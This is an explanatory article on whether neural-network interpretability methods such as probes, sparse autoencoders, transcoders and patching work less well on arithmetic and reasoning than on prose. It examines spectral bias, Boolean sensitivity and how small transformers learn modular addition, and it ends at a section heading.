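# Do interpretability methods that work on natural language fail on arithmetic, code and reasoning?

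## The question, the methods and the meanings of frequency

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers. Its layers update these vectors one after another, and the final vector determines which token comes next. Researchers call the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. They can record every activation, but the raw numbers are unreadable, so they have built a range of methods for finding features in them. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents.

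Many interpretability methods were developed on ordinary prose, and researchers now apply them to models that calculate, write programs and reason through long problems. It is not obvious that the methods are as reliable there. Changing one word in a film review usually shifts the verdict only a little, but changing one digit in a sum makes the old answer wrong and can change every digit of it, as when 999 + 0 becomes 999 + 1. Several methods assume that what they look for varies smoothly, adds up linearly or appears in single directions. If that holds for topics and names but not for carries and brackets, a method could give a neat but wrong account of the computations where a small error ruins the result.

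In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that one current method reproduces a model's computation less well on arithmetic and complex reasoning than on factual recall and syntax. They suggest that the computation in those tasks may be too complex for a few linear features to approximate. They give no figures and cite no experiment for the comparison, so it is only an informed expectation.

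### The methods and what each one assumes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

The simplest way to read an activation is with a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as sentences in the past or present tense, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b predicts the label from the activation h. This assumes that the quantity lies along a direction, so that moving the activation along w raises the predicted value in proportion, regardless of the rest of the vector. The strong form of this assumption holds that every activation is roughly a sum of feature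 directions, each scaled by its strength. The weaker form holds that only some concepts are represented as directions. Barez and colleagues find support for the weaker form and list algorithmic representations among the counterexamples to the strong one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

A probe needs labels, so it finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the assumption that each activation x is a sum of a few unknown directions out of a very large set. Their SAE computes a list of coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises

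loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second sums the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Each coefficient belongs to one latent, a unit with its own direction in activation space. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each latent.

Language shaped both the training and the testing of this method. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained the SAEs for their main causal test on about 7 million activations from the Pile, a large text corpus. The test used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop, Alice gives someone a snack, and the model has to supply "Bob". Editing a few latents steered the answer with fewer changes than principal component analysis, the standard statistical alternative, needed. The loss doesn't refer to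 any task, though. Training favors latents that reduce the reconstruction error on the training text, so a direction that matters only in long division may get no latent if the text contains little long division.

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the network but not how the network produced it. A transcoder models how an MLP produces its output. It computes a few active latents from the MLP's input and combines their directions to predict the output, and it is trained with much the same loss as an SAE. This assumes more than an SAE does, because the computation as well as its result has to break into a small number of units, each with a simple trigger and a fixed contribution. Barez and colleagues observe that many algorithmic tasks are more naturally described by operations such as "add 3" than by features. They point to an alternative whose basic units are whole transformations,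 so that a learned rotation can represent an addition. The latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers, and the survey expects this method to do worse on arithmetic. It is far from perfect on prose too. When researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts from the Pile.

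The logit lens requires no training. A model's output layer is a matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token, and the lens applies that same matrix to an activation from the middle of the network. If "Paris" scores highest at layer 20 of 40, the model has apparently reached that answer by then. The method works only to the extent that middle layers store information in the format the output layer decodes, which they often do not. It also shows only information that a token can represent, such as the name of a city, so it may miss a carry or a nesting depth.

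The four methods described so far are observational, whereas activation patching intervenes in the computation. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The component's effect is the resulting drop in some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The method assumes little about how the model computes its output, because the model itself is run with the replacement in place. It is slow because each component needs its own run, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the same effect from a gradient but assumes that the output changes smoothly.

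Patching many components leads to a circuit: a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a corrupted input, one altered so that the right answer no longer follows:

faithfulness = (M of the circuit − M of the corrupted run) / (M of the full model − M of the corrupted run)

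If the right answer scores 4 units above the wrong one in the full model, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the circuit alone, the faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Barez and colleagues, who give a ratio of this form, warn that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0 and becomes erratic when the denominator is small. The denominator is small whenever the model can barely do the task, which is common in arithmetic.

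### Why networks learn slow functions first

The worry about exact tasks is also based on a finding about training. One can build almost any function of a number by adding sine waves. The function changes gradually where slow waves dominate and rapidly where fast waves are strong. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves that completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. The researchers named this tendency spectral bias.

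Part of the proposed explanation is that a high-frequency wave has steep slopes, and the sizes of the network's weights limit how steep its output can be. Weights grow only gradually during training, so the network can't produce steep slopes until late.

In a companion experiment, Rahaman and colleagues changed all the weights of trained networks in random directions and measured how much of each wave remained. Changes that weakened the fast waves left the slow ones largely intact. They interpret this to mean that a fast wave requires many weights to be finely adjusted to one another, so the settings that produce it take up a small part of the space of possible networks.

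The experiment in the same work that matters most for interpretability complicates this result. The researchers placed their data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. A point at position z along the curve, from 0 to 1, sits at angle 2πz and at distance 1 + ½ sin(2πLz) from the centre, where L is the number of petals. The target was again a sum of waves, now with 20 to 200 cycles over the length of the curve, but the network received only each point's two coordinates. On a plain circle, with no petals, the network learned the fast waves late, as before. With more petals, the delay shrank and the whole task became easier. As z increases on a flower with many petals, the point moves repeatedly toward and away from the centre, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly with z.

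A function's frequency therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Each layer of a network produces new coordinates for the next, so a computation that is jagged as a function of the input may be smooth as a function of the activations. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

### Four things that "frequency" can mean

The experiments above use continuous inputs, and frequency in them means cycles per unit of input. A language model receives text and numbers as discrete tokens, so frequency needs a different meaning.

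For strings of bits, the counterpart of frequency is degree. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin write each bit as +1 or −1 and express any function of the bits as a unique weighted sum of products of bits. The degree is the largest number of bits that appear together in one product in that sum. A related measure, sensitivity, is the number of bits in a given input that change the output when flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs.

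Two functions of three bits show the difference. The majority function returns whichever value at least two of the bits have, and it can be written as

majority = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

With three +1s this gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and with two +1s and one −1 it gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, as it should. The parity function depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd, and it is simply

parity = x₁x₂x₃

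Over the eight possible inputs, the products are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the square of a term's weight is its share of the total variance. Majority has four terms with weights of size ½, and each accounts for a quarter of the variance. A linear fit can use the three single-bit terms but not the product of all three bits, so it explains 75% of the variance. Parity has no single-bit terms, so its best linear fit is zero for every input and explains 0%.

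The average sensitivity is 1.5 for majority and 3 for parity. When all the bits agree, no single flip changes the majority, while in the other six cases two of the three flips do. Every flip changes parity. In Hahn and Rofin's formula connecting the two measures, average sensitivity is the sum, over all terms, of the squared weight times the number of bits in the term. For majority that is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. The gap widens quickly with length, since for n bits majority has an average sensitivity of about √n and parity has n.

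Probe accuracy can be misleading even in this small case. If the probe only has to get the sign right, the linear part of majority is enough to predict majority perfectly. The formula for majority also contains minus one half of parity, so the opposite of majority agrees with parity on six of the eight inputs. A linear classifier can therefore reach 75% accuracy on parity, even though a linear fit explains none of its variance. This advantage shrinks towards zero with more bits, but on small problems an accuracy well above 50% does not prove that the quantity lies along a direction.

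Over the integers, frequency means cycles per step of 1, though it is often easier to use the period, the number of steps per cycle. The last decimal digit of n repeats every 10 steps. Whether n is odd or even repeats every 2 steps, the shortest period any alternating pattern can have on the integers. A number's rough size changes slowly. When a network represents n by the sine and cosine of 2πn/T for some period T, researchers call the pair a Fourier feature.

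The choice of coordinates matters as much here as it did for the flower. Oddness has the highest possible frequency over the integers. But when the number is written in binary, oddness depends only on the last bit, so it is a function of degree one, the lowest degree a non-constant function of bits can have.

Frequency can also describe how fast a quantity changes from token to token in a text. The topic of an article may stay the same for pages, whereas the number of open brackets in a program can change at every token. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) make a corresponding distinction for images, between the frequency of the function that a classifier computes and the frequencies within an image, where fine stripes are high-frequency and broad patches are low-frequency. The two can interact, since their classifiers most readily learned functions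 of the low image frequencies that are common in photographs.

Papers on sparse autoencoders use "frequency" in yet another sense, to mean how often a latent is active. Barez and colleagues mention that a latent active less than 0.01% of the time may count as dead. How often a latent is active is unrelated to how fast anything varies, so a rare latent may track something that changes slowly or something that changes at every token.

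### The hypothesis, taken apart

The suspicion that interpretability methods that work on natural language fail on exact tasks combines three claims: training leads networks to smooth functions, interpretability methods rely on that smoothness, and algorithmic tasks violate it. Each claim can be false while the others are true.

There is good evidence that training leads to smooth functions, including in transformers. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, a transformer that computes it must be brittle, meaning that on long inputs even a tiny change to its weights substantially alters its output. In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this brittleness rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for majority. They also trained transformers on some of the input-output pairs of random ten-bit functions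 and found that the functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones. Hahn and Rofin call this an analogue of spectral bias for sequences. Their proofs concern the limit of very long inputs and transformers without the left-to-right restriction of ordinary language models, so it is unclear how strongly the results apply to any particular model.

A tendency to learn smooth functions first does not prevent a network from learning sharp ones. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity for inputs of every length and that two layers are enough. They also construct a four-layer version that avoids the unrealistic design choices of earlier constructions. Among trained networks, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that more accurate image classifiers varied less between pictures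 of the same class and more between pictures of different classes. A network that has learned a task with sharp boundaries has sharp boundaries inside it, regardless of the order in which it learned them. Researchers apply interpretability methods after training, when the network has already either overcome the bias or failed to.

Some interpretability methods explicitly rely on smoothness. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain a model's output by hiding words of the input and fitting a simple function of which words remain. They assume this function has few terms and low degree. The assumption worked well on film reviews and question answering, and on the reviews about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full fit. Even on these tasks, purely linear explanations stopped improving as the data grew, and adding interactions between words helped. The assumption would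 fail outright on a task like parity, where the output depends only on the product of all the inputs.

Probes and SAEs, by contrast, take activations as input, so they need the quantity to lie along directions in the activations. How sharply it varies with the text does not matter. Suppose a network computes the parity x₁x₂x₃ in its early layers and stores the result along one direction. A linear probe on the input bits would explain 0% of the variance of parity, but a linear probe on the activations a few layers later would explain all of it. Spectral bias is therefore at most an indirect threat to these methods. The direct threat is that a network may store its intermediate results in some other geometric form, such as a circle.

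Algorithmic tasks and sensitive tasks overlap but are not the same. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) adds multiplication and finding the median to the functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that a function that depends on only k of its input bits has an average sensitivity of at most k, however long the input. Looking up one entry in a list follows an exact rule but is not sensitive in this sense. Small changes can matter in prose too, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

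Written reasoning makes the distinction even less clear. A model that computes parity in one go has to compute a function of maximal sensitivity. If it writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only the last result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin show that the sensitivity of each step then stays bounded, and in their experiments the brittleness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, may therefore turn a highly sensitive task into a series of steps with low sensitivity.

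### What a fair test needs

A method's poor score on an arithmetic task is, by itself, weak evidence that the task is the cause. Testing that requires applying the same method to the same model on both kinds of task, because models, and layers within a model, differ in how easy they are to interpret. The model must also be competent at both. If it gets half of its multiplications wrong, there may be no clean algorithm to find, and an accurate method will give a messy explanation. The training text also matters for SAEs and transcoders, since a dictionary trained on web pages has an advantage on web pages.

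Even a positive result can mislead when the two kinds of task come from different sources. Researchers usually take deductive, inductive and abductive problems from separate benchmarks, so a probe can appear to distinguish the types of reasoning by recognising each benchmark's layout. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined a model that answered 86% of such problems correctly. The type of reasoning the model wrote out matched the problem's label in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Comparing language with arithmetic carries the same risk, because prompts full of digits and equals signs look different from prose however the model processes them.

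The premise that interpretability developed on language is also only partly true. It fits SAEs and transcoders well, and it fits probes, which became popular in the 2010s as a way to look for syntactic categories and sentence length. It doesn't fit the study of circuits. In the 1990s researchers extracted finite-state machines from small recurrent networks, and some of the best-known early circuits in transformers complete repeated sequences such as A B C A B, or perform modular arithmetic and integer addition in toy models. For that work, the doubt is whether the findings transfer to natural language. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which builds a language model with a known set of internal units for checking interpretability methods, objects that earlier controlled testbeds do not process natural language, so it is unclear how their findings transfer to real models.

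## Modular addition: a jagged function with a smooth internal form

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, seven hours after 10 o'clock is 5 o'clock, because 17 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The output can jump when an input changes by 1. With p = 113, 60 + 52 gives 112, but raising either number by 1 gives 0. Modular addition has nonetheless become the standard test case for fully reverse-engineering a network, so a jump in the output does not by itself make interpretability methods fail.

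### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. The model read three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and had to produce the sum at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and applied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so that only weights that keep reducing the loss stay large.

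The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". In this experiment, it happened only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

The algorithm the researchers found in the trained model works with angles. The embedding, the table that converts each token into a vector, represents the number a by the Fourier features cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the 113 numbers around a circle. The network uses five values of k, so each number has a position on five circles.

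The attention block and the MLP then add the two angles, using the identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Geometrically, this is a rotation by the angle of a followed by a rotation by the angle of b. A full turn returns to the starting point, so no separate step is needed to take the remainder. Going from a sum of 112 to 113 is the same rotation as any other increase of one.

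The output layer has to turn the resulting angle into a score for every candidate answer c. It uses a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The right-hand side is linear in the two quantities already computed, so a matrix can evaluate it for all 113 candidates. Adding up the frequencies, each with some weight αₖ, gives

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

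A small case shows why the network needs several frequencies. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so the right answer is 2, and set the weights to 1.

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| k = 3 | 0.623 | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Sum | 0.401 | −0.277 | 2 | −0.277 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −1.123 |

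With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.623, a margin of 0.377. The wave with k = 3 gives those neighbours very low scores. With both waves, the right answer scores 2 and the runners-up 0.401, a margin of about 1.60. Adding k = 2 would give 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other. For p = 113, a single wave with k = 1 would give a margin of only 0.0015, so one circle is a poor solution even though it ranks the answers correctly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a simpler network that learns all the frequencies, with the waves reinforcing one another at the right answer.

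### Deleting frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites any table of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding and found nearly all of its weight at six frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). To test whether the model depended on these, they transformed the output scores for all pairs (a, b), set chosen waves to zero and measured the loss again.

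Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The absolute gain is tiny because the model was already almost perfect. But models rarely do better using only the explained part of their computation, and the improvement suggests that the unexplained part was mostly noise.

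The researchers also intervened inside the network. If the network uses the algorithm, its output layer should depend on only ten directions in the activations of the 512 MLP neurons, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. The fit to individual neurons was looser, with a single-frequency formula explaining more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas increased the loss by 3%.

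### Grokking in three phases

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to detect it in earlier versions of the network. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the key frequencies, so it falls once the Fourier algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output lacks those frequencies, so it is low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as it relies more on the algorithm.

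In the first 1,400 epochs, the network was memorising. The training loss and the excluded loss both fell while the restricted loss stayed high. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The network was gradually building the Fourier circuit, long before its test accuracy jumped. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank much faster and the test loss suddenly dropped. The researchers interpret this as weight decay removing the memorised solution, which had become redundant.

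Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so they can explain grokking only after the fact. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

### A choice of coordinates

This success depended largely on the Fourier transform. One of the researchers had noticed early on that the model's internals were periodic, and in the Fourier basis a dense table of weights had only a few large entries. A linear probe trained to predict the sum as a number from 0 to 112 would have failed. The best linear fit from the ten sines and cosines of the key frequencies explains only about 0.6% of the variance in the sum, although those ten values determine it exactly. A probe with a separate score for each of the 113 answers would succeed, since the network's own output layer is such a probe. Large language models also contain Fourier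 features for numbers, so the choice of method matters outside toy networks too.

Spectral bias over the integers doesn't predict which frequencies this network will learn, because the network receives each number as a separate token and nothing in the input places 5 nearer to 6 than to 90. One key frequency is k = 52, whose wave completes a cycle every 2.2 integers, close to the fastest alternation possible. But a wave is only slow or fast relative to an ordering of the numbers, and the usual ordering has no special meaning for this network. On the circle with k = 14, for example, neighbouring numbers differ by 8, and listing the integers in that order (0, 8, 16, 24 and so on) makes the k = 14 wave the slowest there is.

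Networks with other architectures also learn Fourier features, though less cleanly. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two MLPs on addition modulo 97. After grokking, five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy (the summed squares) of the transformer's embedding but only about 75% in the MLPs. Knowing that networks use a Fourier basis does not explain why training leads to it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theoretical work had to assume the Fourier basis was relevant, and tries instead to derive the selection of Fourier modes from the training data.

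### Clock or pizza

Researchers agreed on the coordinates but still disagreed about the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and named the algorithm described above the clock. It requires multiplying a feature of a by a feature of b, which an attention block can do. They wondered what would happen if they held the attention constant, so that the model could only average the two embeddings before the MLP.

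That network still solved the task and still placed the numbers on circles. The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, at

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

where Eₐ and E_b are the positions of a and b. For a given sum, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so each possible answer owns a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name pizza. The MLP then doubles the angle, which makes the two opposite slices coincide. The scores of the two algorithms at one frequency differ by a single factor:

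clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness when a and b sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which belongs to no slice. In the example with p = 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are 154 degrees apart on the k = 1 circle, so the factor is 0.223 and the margin falls from 0.377 to 0.084. On the k = 3 circle they are only 103 degrees apart and the factor is 0.623. With both circles, the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of 0.846 and the runners-up 0.339, so each circle helps with pairs that the other handles badly. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in their network, which got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

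They distinguished the two algorithms in several ways. A pizza network depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients of its output with respect to each should agree. On average, these gradients were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in its scores.

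The clock formula explained about 75% of that same variance, even though it describes the wrong algorithm. Comparing it with the rival hypothesis revealed the error. Explanations in this field are often partial, so a researcher who had only the clock in mind might have accepted 75% as a reasonable result and blamed the remainder on noise.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the network's width and the strength of its attention between the two extremes, and found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms. They concluded that small changes in set-up can lead to different algorithms for the same data. This is a problem for interpretability, because researchers might learn little about one model from a mechanism found in another.

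Two papers from 2025 dispute the conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, if p is 91 (7 × 13), the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 together determine a number modulo 91. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set, and the two sets share one number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors to use, but the waves can narrow the answer in a similar way. In the table for p = 7, the k = 1 wave gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the k = 3 wave to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

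McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies such a scheme needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their bound implies that six frequencies give the right answer a lead of at least 0.6 over every other answer with 90% probability. Nanda and colleagues observed a similar number, five. Networks with only one hidden layer and no trainable embedding instead learn all the available frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

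Both the clock and the pizza fit their scheme, so it does not show which operation a given network performs. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues published and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the ReLU. If the clock network had already added the angles by that point, the activations should have formed a circle. Instead, they formed a filled disc, as in the pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

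Only a design that passes the two embeddings to the MLP side by side looked different. Its activations formed a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface made by two independent circles, and the disc is a linear projection of that torus. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of transformer share a representation at the first layer of neurons, but they do not by themselves explain why the transformers' gradients differed so much.

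### How one frequency wins

The experiments so far do not show how a neuron comes to have a single frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual neurons through training in a two-layer network with p = 23. A neuron's initial weights are random, so they contain a little of all 11 frequencies. Each frequency has a strength and a phase (the position of the wave's peak) in both the input and output weights. He and colleagues prove that, when the initial weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently at first. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out strong and its output phase is close to twice its input phase. A small initial advantage compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. The proof uses a squaring activation function instead of ReLU, but the ReLU networks in their experiments ended up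 with the same pattern.

The same competition is part of their explanation of grokking. When they withheld a quarter of the pairs, the network first memorised the training data, and each neuron kept a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then pruned the losing frequencies while the winner kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence and slowly brought the test accuracy towards 100%. Nanda and colleagues describe the same role for weight decay but different timing. In their earlier experiment, the weights were already shrinking before the test loss dropped, whereas here the total size of the weights was still growing during the drop. The networks and the share of withheld data also differed, so the two results may not conflict. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) isolates the effect of shrinking weights in a simulation that holds the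 training loss at exactly zero. Circles and delayed generalisation also appeared in this simulation.

He and colleagues describe the finished network as a vote. Each neuron gives a noisy score based on one frequency and one phase, and the noise mostly cancels when the phases spread evenly around the circle. Assuming a squaring activation and equal numbers of neurons for every frequency, they derive the exact total. Up to a common factor, the score of c is

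−1 + p/2 (if c is the sum) + p/4 (if c is 2a) + p/4 (if c is 2b)

with all sums taken modulo p. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5, the answers 6 and 5 (twice 3 and twice 6) score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The two smaller peaks come from the pizza factor.

One of their experiments supports the pizza account more directly. They replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power. It fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with the identity function and the cube, which lack the symmetric part that the other three share.

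### What a sparse autoencoder finds

All of these researchers knew or suspected that they should look for waves. An SAE has no such prior knowledge.

SAEs are poorly suited to representing circles. A sine and a cosine specify any point on a circle, but both can be negative and an SAE's coefficients cannot, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the circle exactly and will often use many more. With four latents at right angles, a point midway between two of them requires coefficients that add up to 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents the worst case is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. The loss penalises this sum, and each additional latent lowers it slightly. As latents are added, each is active on a shorter arc, a pattern researchers call tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found tiling in SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents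 on a toy circle, and warns that an SAE may use latents for such small gains instead of representing rarer features.

In November 2026, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues ran the experiment on an actual modular-addition network in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. They trained a small network to simultaneously add modulo 53 and copy a list of eight numbers, at most two of which were active at a time. The copying task served as a control because it suits the assumption that each feature has its own direction. The network's activations had 16 dimensions. The addition used two frequencies, k = 10 and k = 19, and 99.5% of its variance lay in four dimensions, two for each frequency's circle. The copying task occupied eight others. Training covered every pair of numbers to be added, so the experiment does not test generalisation to unseen sums.

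They then trained an SAE with 28 latents on these activations. Of these latents, 22 tiled the torus formed by the two circles, which four numbers describe exactly. The other six were used for the copying task, which has eight independent quantities, so there were too few latents for each quantity to have its own. This looks like the trade-off that the toy circle suggested, though one small SAE is weak evidence for it.

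Mackey and colleagues also found a way to distinguish the two groups of latents. If a feature has its own direction, making it stronger moves the activation along that direction. On a circle centred at zero, a small change in the angle moves the activation at right angles to its position. They therefore split an activation into a tangent part, along the directions in which small changes of input would move it, and a normal part at right angles to those directions. Keeping only the tangent part preserved copying almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged copying. The share of a latent's direction that lay in the normal part also predicted almost exactly how strongly that latent was associated with the Fourier circles (R² = 0.9988).

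The method worked with tangent directions estimated from neighbouring input embeddings, so it does not require knowing the frequencies in advance. Estimates from neighbouring activations were noisier. The separation is this clean only because the circles are nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart.

Tiling is a usable description for some purposes, since the 22 latents show where in the activations the addition takes place and the SAE kept them separate from the copying latents. But it would be a mistake to read the latents one at a time. Neighbouring numbers on the k = 10 circle differ by 16, so a latent that covers one arc would be active for sums such as 21, 37, 0, 16 and 32. A researcher who inspected only that latent's strongest inputs would see a seemingly arbitrary list and might discard the latent as uninterpretable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders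 Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a language model's representation of the days of the week, where only the whole group of latents carries the geometry. SAEs tile a counting curve in another language model similarly.

Tiling does not explain the algorithm. Describing a, b and their sum with 22 patches each would turn addition into a lookup table with 22 × 22 = 484 entries, which would look like memorisation. The table would not show the rotation, which is the reason the network generalises. A researcher could recover the rotation by plotting the latents' directions together and noticing the circles, but would have to do that geometry by hand after the SAE has finished.

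The pizza algorithm poses a harder problem, because its interesting step happens between activations. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by listing its outputs for all inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how it does so: the neurons carry out a numerical integration. Write θ for the angle w(a+b). A neuron with phase φ receives cos(θ/2 + φ), apart from a factor that all the neurons share, and its output weight is proportional to cos 2φ. ReLU(x) equals ½(x + |x|), and the plain x terms cancel across the neurons. The sum of the rest approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

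∫ |cos(θ/2 + φ)| cos 2φ dφ = (4/3) cos θ

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so their sum approximates an integral. This integral requires the doubled phases that He and colleagues measured.

Even in theory, an SAE seems to have little to find here. The frequencies, overall scales and spacing of the rectangles determine nearly everything else about the neurons' activations, and no direction among them stands for a concept that is present on some inputs and absent on others. An SAE might reconstruct all the activations accurately without revealing that they add up to an integral. This argument has no experimental support. The SAE of Mackey and colleagues does not test it, because it read activations from after the MLP, where the sum already lay on its circles. A transcoder would at least target the right step, since it predicts the MLP's output from its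 input. But its latents are also ReLU units, so it would probably replace the network's rectangles with other rectangles.

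## Reading numbers from language models: straight-line and periodic probes

The networks described so far did little except modular addition, but a language model also has to handle numbers in prices, dates and recipes. Researchers first looked for these numbers with linear probes, assuming that a number's size, or its logarithm, is represented along a line. The probes' estimates rose with the true value but seldom matched the exact integer. This suggested that language models store numbers only approximately, which would also help explain their mistakes in arithmetic.

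In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that the probes were at fault. Earlier work had found wave-like patterns in how networks represent numbers, so they built a probe to detect those patterns. In most of the models they tested, the probe recovered nearly every integer from 0 to 999 exactly.

### Why a line misreads a circle

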